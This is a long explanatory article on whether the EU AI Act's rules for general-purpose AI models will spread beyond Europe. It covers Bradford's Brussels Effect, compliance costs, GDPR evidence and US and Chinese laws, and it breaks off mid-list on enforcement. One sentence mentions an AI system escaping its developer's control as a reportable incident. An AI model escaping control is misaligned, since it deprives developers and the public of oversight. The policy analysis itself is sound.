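# Will the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models spread worldwide? One compliant product or separate EU versions

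## The Brussels Effect and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU, through companies' choices or other governments' laws. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012. Bradford gives examples of companies that follow EU rules in products Americans use every day, including cosmetics, breakfast cereal and Facebook's privacy settings.

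Artificial intelligence is a newer candidate for the Brussels Effect. The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, in the EU. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. EU law will help shape the products people use in Ohio or Brazil if these developers sell the EU-compliant model everywhere, but not if they build a separate version for the EU or leave the EU market.

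### The two forms of the effect

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can export its rules without treaties, international bodies or the cooperation of other countries. A 2020 book of the same name developed the theory. The EU regulates only its own market, but foreign companies have to comply if they want to sell there. Once a company has redesigned its product for Europe, keeping a second, laxer version for other markets may cost more than it saves. If so, the company sells the European version everywhere. This is the de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it.

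The de jure effect occurs when other governments adopt laws similar to the EU's. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the original article, explains how the de facto effect can lead to it. An exporter that has paid to meet EU standards competes at home against firms that do not export and do not bear that cost, so it has a reason to lobby its own government for the same rules. Often no such law follows. Bradford's examples are American competition, privacy and food safety law, which did not change while much of global business followed EU rules.

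Bradford wrote of "involuntary incentives", meaning that most of the firms concerned would prefer another rule but comply because losing the European market would be worse. This distinguishes the Brussels Effect from a negotiated treaty and from coercion through sanctions or trade conditions.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has had a mixed influence outside the EU. When it took effect in 2018, Microsoft announced that it would extend GDPR compliance to customers worldwide, while Facebook promised to apply only parts of the law globally. Japan set up an independent agency for privacy complaints to conform with the EU's rules, but it did so during trade negotiations with the EU, so market forces were not the only cause. Facebook's choice matters most for AI because it shows that a company can apply some of a law's rules worldwide and limit the rest to the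 EU.

### Bradford's five conditions

A large market is not enough to produce the effect. Earlier writers on the "California Effect", the tendency of strict Californian standards to become the standard for other US states, had stressed market size and economies of scale. Bradford added further conditions, partly to explain why the EU sets global rules and other large economies mostly do not. There are five:

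1. Market size. Access to EU customers has to be worth more to foreign companies than compliance costs them. Few phone makers could afford to lose every shop from Lisbon to Helsinki.
2. Regulatory capacity. The EU needs officials with the expertise and the legal power to enforce its rules. Its competition authorities stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although both companies were American and the US Justice Department had approved the deal.
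3. Stringent rules. A product that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. A toy made without a softener that the EU bans can go on sale in Texas, but a Texan toy that contains it cannot go on sale in Paris.
4. Inelastic targets. Whatever the EU regulates must be unable to move away. A shopper in Munich stays in Munich when the rules tighten, whereas an investment fund can take its capital elsewhere.
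5. Indivisible production. Making one version has to be easier or cheaper than making two. After the EU required USB-C charging ports on phones, Apple put them on iPhones worldwide.

Whether the EU's rules for AI models spread worldwide depends mostly on indivisibility, the difficulty of making separate products for different markets. A large market, capable officials and customers who stay put explain why a company obeys EU rules inside the EU. But if the company can cheaply make a different product for Texas, those conditions give it no reason to obey the same rules there.

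Bradford distinguished legal, technical and economic reasons why a company might not split its production. The General Electric merger was legally indivisible, since two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe. Apple's reason for making one iPhone design was economic, since it could have made two but one was simpler. Whether a company would split an AI model into separate versions depends on which part of the product a rule affects, and therefore on how developers build these models.

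### How developers make and sell a general-purpose model

A developer first collects text, computer code, images and other data, much of it scraped from the public internet and some of it licensed or machine-generated. The developer then filters out duplicates and junk.

The developer then pre-trains the model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers known as parameters or weights. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in passages of text from the collected data, while software adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pre-training gives the model most of its general knowledge and skill. It can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months, so developers are reluctant to repeat it.

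A newly pre-trained model is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on examples of good answers, human or automated ratings of its responses, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Developers add some safeguards during fine-tuning, for instance by training the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Other safeguards are outside the model. Separate filters screen what users type and what the model produces, and developers can also monitor accounts or restrict features to certain customers.

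The finished model reaches users in three main ways. The first is an app or website, such as a chatbot. The second is an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In both cases the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can change it, add a filter or block a country at any time. The third is to publish the weights for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

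Other businesses build on these models. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuners, who train an existing model further for a specific purpose; integrators, who embed a model in a product such as software for screening job applicants; and deployers, such as a hospital or bank that uses the result. A large technology company may play all of these roles at once.

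A developer who wants a separate European version can split production early or late. An early fork, during data collection or pre-training, requires a second model. A late fork, after pre-training, changes only the fine-tuning, filters, features or regional access. Because an early fork takes much more effort, a rule about training data could spread very differently from a rule about a chatbot's features.

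### Which models the Act covers

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, the finished products built on them. Its best-known categories, such as "high-risk" software for sorting CVs or scoring credit applications, concern systems and their uses. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, whatever their eventual use.

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a developer could argue at length about what counts as general.

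The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. Under the test, the Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job. A smaller model can fall within it if it turns out to be unusually versatile.

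A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. Around the time the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 possibly above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

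General-purpose models with systemic risk are a smaller class that carries extra safety duties. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. The European Commission has described systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

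Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would just about reach the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives that figure in the text in force since 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation, whereas the 10^23 figure appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise by itself.

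According to the European Commission, the compute counted towards the 10^25 threshold includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer then discards. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose skills it distils into a smaller one. A distilled model may therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, but the Commission can designate such a model as one with systemic risk whatever its compute.

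A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and must meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a model because of its safeguards, so a company could not free a European version from those duties by adding more filters to the same model.

### Who must comply, and why location does not matter

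The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or other body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the model is free. A company that commissions a model from another and releases it as its own is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is still the provider.

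Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission's guidelines give examples, including access through an API or cloud service, a public download, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. Use in a purely internal process can also count, if the process is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

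These definitions cover American and Chinese companies. The current wording of Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are established in the EU or "in a third country". A company in San Francisco that opens its chatbot to users in Germany is a provider, and so is a company in Hangzhou that offers its model's weights for commercial download in Germany. Most providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before they launch.

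Selling through another company does not exempt a developer from the Act. Suppose an American developer sells a model to another American company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in France. On the European Commission's reading, the developer has placed its model on the EU market and is the provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the other company still brings the model to France, that company becomes the provider instead. The developer's business customers therefore have to give up using the model in the EU or take on the provider's duties themselves.

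Companies that modify someone else's model usually do not become providers. The guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Few modifications came near that level in 2025. A company that exceeds it is responsible only for its own changes, unless the original is a model with systemic risk. In that case, the full safety duties apply to the modified model.

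The Commission treats a provider's own changes differently. It dates a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run and counts everything the provider later does to it as part of the same model. Two versions that one company fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network would therefore count as one model. The guidelines give no example of a company that sells one such version in the EU and the other only elsewhere, and it is unsettled how far the duties would apply to the second version. A developer faces this uncertainty if it splits the versions after pre-training. If the second version has its own pre-training run, the argument for treating it as a separate model is much stronger.

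The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork and from having to appoint an EU representative. To qualify, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and the developer must not charge for it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. A licence that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users does not qualify, and models with systemic risk get no exemption.

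The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines still matter in practice, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### When the rules apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current text of Article 113, which starts the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Article 101, on fines for providers of these models, and the Commission's powers to investigate them apply only from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. For a year, providers therefore had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. Its AI Office, which supervises them, has been able to use its full powers since August 2026.

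Article 111 gives a provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The Commission counts later updates built on the same pre-training run as part of the same model, so an update to an older model can share the 2027 deadline. A new model first placed on the EU market in the autumn of 2026 had no such grace period.

The July 2026 law amending the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the law's full text.

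## The choice a developer faces: leave, sell one product or sell two

A developer whose model falls under the AI Act faces two decisions, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) drew as a decision tree in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The company first decides whether the EU is still worth serving once the new rules have raised its costs and perhaps made its product less attractive. If it stays, it can sell the EU-compliant version everywhere (single-product compliance) or sell that version only in the EU and a different one elsewhere (differentiation). The de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and also sells the compliant version outside the EU.

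Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company decides whether to leave and whether to sell one version or two at the same time, not in order. It needs only one profitable way to stay. A small developer that can't afford two versions might still stay because selling a single version to everyone is profitable.

### Late releases and licences that exclude Europeans

A developer can also release a model in the United States first and launch it in the EU some months later, once it has finished its European paperwork. Siegmann and Anderljung mention delay only as one way suppliers might respond to higher costs, but for AI models it is a real alternative to staying or leaving. The developer loses a few months of European sales but can still choose any of the other options later. The faster the field moves, the more a delay hurts sales. If rivals overtake a model within six months, a three-month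 delay takes away half the time when it would sell best in Europe.

An outsider cannot tell from a delayed European release whether EU rules have spread. If Europeans eventually receive the same model that Americans already have, the developer may have built it to EU standards from the start and released the compliant version to Americans first. Or the rules may have required only documents and tests, and completing them caused the delay.

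Developers who publish their weights can also leave the EU by using a licence that withholds permission from anyone there. They rely on a legal condition because they cannot recall downloaded copies. This is an easy way to leave, because the developer does not have to check where anyone lives, and the provider's duties pass to any company that brings the model into the EU despite the licence. A hospital in the EU with a legal department will probably obey the licence, but a student may well download the model anyway. A developer can also withdraw only part of its range, by excluding EU users from one model and selling them another.

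### The profit condition

Siegmann and Anderljung assume that a company sells one product if that earns more than selling two. Their reasoning is easier to follow in symbols, each of which covers the commercial life of one model:

- E is the profit from EU customers, before fixed compliance costs.
- F is the fixed cost of complying with the EU rules.
- P₁ is the profit outside the EU from the EU-compliant version, before compliance costs.
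- P₂ is the profit outside the EU from a separate version, before compliance costs.
- V₁ and V₂ are the variable compliance costs of those two versions outside the EU, meaning the costs that grow with the number of customers.
- D is the duplication cost, the extra cost of building and maintaining two versions.
- S is the cost of sorting customers, so that Europeans get the European version.
- L is the cost of complying separately with other countries' laws, when the EU version's tests and documents no longer serve for both.

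The company's total profit is then:

one product: E − F + P₁ − V₁

two products: E − F + P₂ − V₂ − D − S − L

E and F appear in both lines, so they cancel out. One product earns more when:

(P₂ − P₁) + (V₁ − V₂) < D + S + L

The company sells one product if that costs less than selling two. The cost of selling one is the profit lost abroad by offering the compliant version there, plus the added variable cost of compliance abroad. The cost of selling two is that of duplicating the product, sorting customers and complying separately elsewhere.

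Once a company has decided to stay in the EU, the fixed costs of complying don't affect its choice between one product and two, whether they come to one million euros or one hundred million. It has to write a safety framework and prepare documents for the AI Office whether or not it sells the same model outside the EU.

Fixed compliance costs, F, do affect whether the company stays in Europe. A company that leaves earns P₂ − V₂ − S − L, since it must still keep Europeans out and obey other countries' laws. Selling two products earns E − F − D more than this, so it beats leaving only if EU profit, after fixed compliance costs, exceeds the cost of duplication. High fixed compliance costs can drive a company out of Europe, but on their own they don't give it a reason to build a second version.

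Customers outside the EU can usually buy a rival's product that doesn't comply with EU rules, so Siegmann and Anderljung expect them to react more sharply than Europeans to a higher price or a missing feature. That makes P₂ larger than P₁. But P₂ can also be smaller than P₁. In Australia and New Zealand, the EU's CE safety mark signals quality, and a company that gives foreigners a laxer product risks bad press and protests from its staff. If compliance attracts customers, a company may sell one product even when a second would cost almost nothing.

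Some compliance costs grow with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and a company needs more of them as it gains users. A duty that worked like this would be expensive to extend worldwide, whereas a document describing a model costs no more if customers outside the EU read it too.

Making two versions of a product can cost very little if they split at a late stage. Tesla, for instance, reduced the functions of its Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

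Siegmann and Anderljung think separating European customers from others should also be cheap, because a developer can check a user's IP address or rely on national app stores. It would become expensive if regulators punished every mistake, such as each European who reached the American version through a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

The same condition applies to each duty as well as to the whole Act. A company could, for example, provide its documentation to everyone but apply a filter only for Europeans. But the duties affect one another through D. Siegmann and Anderljung observe that companies with separate products for different markets tend to keep them separate when new rules arrive. A developer that trained a second model to avoid one demanding rule on data would already have paid most of the duplication cost, and could then drop other EU duties outside Europe at little extra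 cost.

### Where the condition is too simple

The largest simplification is the assumption that a product which meets EU rules also meets everyone else's, so a company that sells one product never pays L. If Brazil or California required a test that the EU did not, the company would pay for it under either plan, and selling one product would lose part of its advantage. If another country prohibited something that the EU required, no single product could satisfy both.

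Siegmann and Anderljung note that many global companies already offer different products in China, so even a strong Brussels Effect would probably not extend there. China, India and Indonesia also require companies to store or process some data about their residents inside the country, which forces companies to separate part of their operations whatever the EU does.

The EU's own rules could also prevent the Brussels effect. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*, the transcript of an online debate held by the Berlin think tank in November 2022, Anderljung gave the example of a rule requiring developers to retrain a model on European data alone. A developer that complied would have a separate EU model and little reason to sell it in America. The draft Act at the time required makers of high-risk systems to consider the "specific geographical"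 setting in their training data, and a strict reading of that requirement might have had the same result.

The condition also assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed. If every leading developer sells the compliant version worldwide, none loses customers to a laxer competitor, and P₁ stays close to P₂. Siegmann and Anderljung think this convergence is easier in an industry with few large firms. Their example is the EU's voluntary code on illegal hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide.

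The EU duties may also cover a version that a company fine-tunes from the same network and sells only outside the EU, a legal uncertainty specific to AI models. If they do, a late fork saves the developer less than V₁ − V₂, because some of the compliance work continues for both versions.

### What scholars have forecast

The earliest forecasts were about the Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated AI systems by their uses and contained no duties for general-purpose models. When Siegmann and Anderljung published their report in August 2022, the EU institutions were still arguing over whether to add some. While chairing the Council of member states, Slovenia had proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category unless their makers explicitly intended them for high-risk uses. France, which chaired the Council next, wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to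 them, including those on risk management and training data.

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a de facto effect for parts of the Act. They thought such an effect was plausible for some general-purpose systems from large companies, provided that something like the French text became law. They also wrote that a developer with no legal duty to comply might do so anyway, either to protect its reputation or because a customer, such as a company building hiring software on its large language model, required by contract that the model meet EU standards.

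They also saw reasons for doubt. Developers might forbid high-risk uses, as OpenAI then did for applications that helped to decide who got credit, a job or housing. And if fine-tuning or filtering were enough for compliance, developers would not have to change the underlying model. The final Act ruled out the first option, because its duties for general-purpose models apply whatever the eventual use. Whether fine-tuning or filtering is enough still matters, because it determines how much a second version costs.

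Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, was more sceptical. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* summarises Engler's June 2022 report, which also predates the duties for general-purpose models. Engler expected the Act to change AI in mass-produced goods, such as medical devices, and on global platforms such as LinkedIn, where the connections between users would make a separate European algorithm hard to isolate. For more local software, such as a program that assesses CVs, Engler thought companies might comply in the EU and only selectively elsewhere, since a second software workflow is easier to set up than a second production line.

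Engler's argument fits filters and chatbot notices well but pre-training badly, because a second training run is more like the conveyor belt. However, chatbots don't have LinkedIn's reason to be the same everywhere. A recruiter in Munich and an applicant in Ohio need to use the same network, but two chatbot users can get answers from different models without noticing.

The two forecasts differed less than their titles suggest. At a Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anderljung wondered whether the two sides agreed on everything except how to summarise their views. Both sides expected the rules to spread where splitting a product was expensive, but they disagreed, mainly, about how often it would be.

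Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, asked whether the spread of the Act would be a good thing. They first submitted the article in June 2023 and later updated it to reflect the compromise text of early 2024, which included duties for general-purpose models. They expected the Act to produce a Brussels Effect but warned of a "side effect". The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power over the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Almada and Radu argued that these methods protect rights poorly and that other countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness. Their objection doesn't affect the profit condition, but it undermines the assumption that EU values spread with EU rules.

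*The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), published twelve days after the Act entered into force, made the most direct forecast for general-purpose models. It predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act in the United States too, although some smaller firms might leave. Its main reason was the cost of training a second model, which a company might have to do if it wanted to ignore the Act outside Europe, because many of the duties apply before or during training. It argued that ignoring the rules on cybersecurity and incident tracking outside Europe would save little. It even expected companies to respect the EU's copyright opt-out worldwide, since they were already preparing to pay more for training data.

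The argument about training twice supports the forecast only for rules that change the data or the training itself, because only those rules make a second training run necessary. Other duties can apply during training without changing the resulting model. A developer that had to publish a summary of its training data in Europe, for example, could use the same weights in America and leave out the summary. The Center for AI Policy said companies might split their products because safety evaluations could delay a launch, but it called this incentive "tenuous". It also had a political purpose, using the forecast to urge the United States to pass its own AI safety rules.

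Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubted that the Brussels Effect was the right model. Crum preferred "experimentalist governance", a theory in which governments facing a problem that none of them fully understands each try their own rules, watch the others and copy what seems to work. On this account, the Act is one experiment among many, and the EU will learn from other countries as well as teach them. Crum found support in the Act, which often prescribes procedures and leaves the substance to be decided later.

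Crum, writing after the Act included duties for general-purpose models, gave three reasons why AI differs from the internet services that earlier EU laws covered. Its risks are less certain, companies need regulation to make their products trustworthy, and the market may not be dominated by a few technology giants. The third reason affects the profit condition, because many smaller developers would find it harder to converge on one approach. The second seems to favour the Brussels Effect. If customers in Brazil trust a model more because it meets EU rules, a developer gains by selling them that version.

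Crum's theory is most useful for predicting what governments will do. It is less useful for predicting which version a developer will offer American users if its own government does nothing. The dispute over that choice is mainly about cost, and the closest precedent is how companies responded to the GDPR.

### What the GDPR does and does not predict

Siegmann and Anderljung judged that the GDPR had a strong de facto effect. Microsoft, for example, required all its suppliers to comply, which put pressure on Australian software firms that had no EU customers. Later studies measured what companies offered to people outside the EU and found mixed results.

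In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) manually compared the privacy policies on firms' American and European websites. They found that 75% of the firms used the same policy on both, which fits the idea that companies avoid the cost of keeping two standards. American law gives firms little reason to use a single policy, since federal data protection has remained weak, as NYU Law's *Catching Spills* notes in its account of the study.

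Frankenreiter, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concluded the opposite about American online services, most of which gave Europeans more protection than Americans. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter described the data as the privacy policies of about 700 services, gathered weekly over two years. Frankenreiter checked whether the services told American consumers about rights such as the right to be forgotten, and whether they promised Americans the same treatment as Europeans.

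Both results can be right. A company can publish one privacy policy worldwide with a section that gives certain rights only to EU residents. Researchers would count this as one product if they looked for identical documents, but as two if they compared users' rights. Studies of AI models face the same problem, because a developer might publish one safety framework and still run different filters in the EU and the United States.

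Peukert, Bechtold and their co-authors (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that they cut their connections to outside web technology providers after the GDPR took effect. Websites for audiences outside the EU did so too, although the law did not bind them. This is good evidence that EU rules can change products abroad, but it does not show that each website owner compared the cost of one version with the cost of two, since some may have feared that the law covered them.

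By 2026 many large websites handled privacy differently for visitors in the EU. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) examined 525 globally popular sites by loading them from several countries. Of these, 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while many others showed them mainly to Europeans and some showed none. The sites made on average 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when loaded from Germany and Spain than from countries outside the EU. The study calls this a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

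These websites could look up a visitor's location and switch a banner or tracker on or off within a fraction of a second, so running a second version cost almost nothing. Many companies split their service once it was that cheap to do so. WhatsApp did something similar in 2021, when it introduced a compulsory privacy update but applied some of the most criticised parts only outside Europe. An AI developer can likewise switch a regional filter, a chatbot notice or a restricted feature on or off depending on the user's location.

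A shop can erase a customer's account by deleting a row in a database, but a developer cannot remove a text from a trained model this way, because the text's effect is spread across billions of weights. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that it was unclear how the right to erasure should apply to such models. A developer that had to exclude certain texts from a European version of its model would need a second pre-training run or a reliable way to remove what the model had learned from them.

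Siegmann and Anderljung thought the GDPR more likely to spread than most AI rules. Companies collect and organise data at the start of their work, so a separate European system has to split off early, and most of the cost of compliance is fixed. The GDPR also covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. If Siegmann and Anderljung are right, the GDPR's mixed record is a reason not to expect every duty for AI models to spread. But the closer comparison for training rules is the internal system a company uses to decide which data to collect and keep. Cookie banners, privacy policies and counts of trackers don't show whether a company runs one such system or two.

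## Checking that the EU rules are stricter than others and enforced

An EU rule changes what a developer does in America only if it requires something the developer would not otherwise do there. If California law already makes a company publish a safety framework, the company will publish one with or without the EU rule. But strictness can also stop a rule from spreading, because the more an EU duty requires beyond other countries' laws, the more a company may save by complying only in Europe. The duties most likely to spread are therefore stricter than other countries' laws but cheap to apply everywhere.

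The company must also expect someone to check that it follows the rules. Otherwise it has little reason to change its model for Europeans, and then it has no changed model to sell elsewhere.

### What California, New York and China require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the closest American counterpart to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators.

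New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to bring it closer to the California law.

China has no single AI law. Its main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawful training data, and their models' answers must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a national standard, a company should not collect training text from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful.

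| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 for the main measures |
| Who must comply | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; the framework duty also requires revenue above $500 million | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $500 million | Any company offering generative AI to the mainland public |
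| What the company publishes | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Labels on AI-generated content |
| What the regulator receives | Technical documents on request; safety framework and model report under the Code of Practice | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports, sent to a new office in the state's financial regulator | Security assessment and algorithm registration |
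| Deadline for incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Usually 4 hours for major cybersecurity incidents of any kind |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Depends on the law broken; up to 5% of turnover for serious privacy violations |

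Providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

### Where the EU asks for more, and where it doesn't

The EU's safety duties start at a tenth of the American compute threshold. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to assess the model's systemic risks under the EU rules but has no duties under California's SB 53. This difference matters less for the largest companies, because their newest models are probably above both thresholds.

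The Act also specifies more of what a developer must do. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach and then follow it, so a company faces less legal risk from a vague framework that it follows than from an ambitious one that it breaks. California also defines reportable incidents more narrowly. An AI system's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident there if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas under the EU code a serious cyberattack is enough.

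Neither American law requires developers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, or to have a copyright policy, as the EU does. California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but the law creates no regulator that can demand access to a model, test it and take it off the market.

The table lists a summary of training data only for the EU, but another Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets since January 2026. The EU template requires more detail, including the names of the most heavily scraped websites, and only that extra detail could spread to California because of the EU.

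SB 53 goes further than the EU in two ways. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Signatories of the EU code send theirs to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps manage systemic risk. SB 53 also covers risks from models a company uses internally, while the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, doubts more generally that the EU's law is the strictest, given the EU's limited powers over fundamental rights.

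A developer can comply with the American and European laws with one product by writing a single framework that meets both sets of requirements and reporting each incident by the earliest deadline. This overlap makes a second version less attractive, because the company would have to repeat some of the work. It also makes the EU's influence harder to detect, because a company may have published its framework to comply with California law.

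Chinese law could conflict directly with EU law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Commission's AI Office counts as such a body, a developer in Hangzhou could break Chinese law by answering its requests for data, or EU law by refusing. China's content rules are a commercial obstacle, because few Europeans would choose a chatbot that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, even if it is legal there.

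### Washington's attempts to override state laws

US states matter here because the United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered burdensome.

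An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to pass a statute overriding it or a court to strike it down. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for such a statute. Some in Congress want stricter federal rules instead. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year. The Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

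If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the EU would become the only Western regulator requiring some of these safety measures from American developers. More of the measures that developers applied in the United States could then count as a Brussels Effect, but developers would also save more by not applying them there. A strict federal law would have the opposite result, since developers would have to apply similar safeguards in the United States anyway, and less of what they did there could be attributed to the EU.

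### When other governments copy the EU

EU-style laws in other countries also favor selling one compliant product everywhere. A separate non-EU version is profitable only if enough customers live where the developer may sell it. Each country that copies an EU duty shrinks that group, while the cost of building the second version stays the same. A similar law in Peru would barely affect a developer's decision, but one in the United States would nearly guarantee a single product.

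Few governments have copied the Act closely. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had two AI laws modelled on the Act, though analysts doubted that the country could enforce them. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of its provisions. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but Britain, Japan and Singapore have preferred lighter rules.

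South Korea's law uses some of the EU's language about risk and transparency, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. A developer is unlikely to redesign a model to avoid a fine that small. Laws like this may still require paperwork, which would give a company some reason to reuse its EU documents.

Bradford expected exporters to lobby at home for EU-style laws, but Almada points out that companies may lobby against such laws if they find the rules too burdensome or can avoid them by selling different products. An American developer that can make a separate European version cheaply would gain by opposing an American copy of the Act, because that law would stop it from selling its other version at home.

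### From a request to a fine

The AI Office enforces the duties for general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf, so a slow regulator in one member state can't block a case as it might under other parts of the Act. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had named their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. That delay affects high-risk systems such as recruitment software much more than it affects the companies behind ChatGPT or Gemini.

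The Commission has four main ways to act on a model, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, lists by article:

1. Information request. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and answers. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second, and a company that ignores that one too risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
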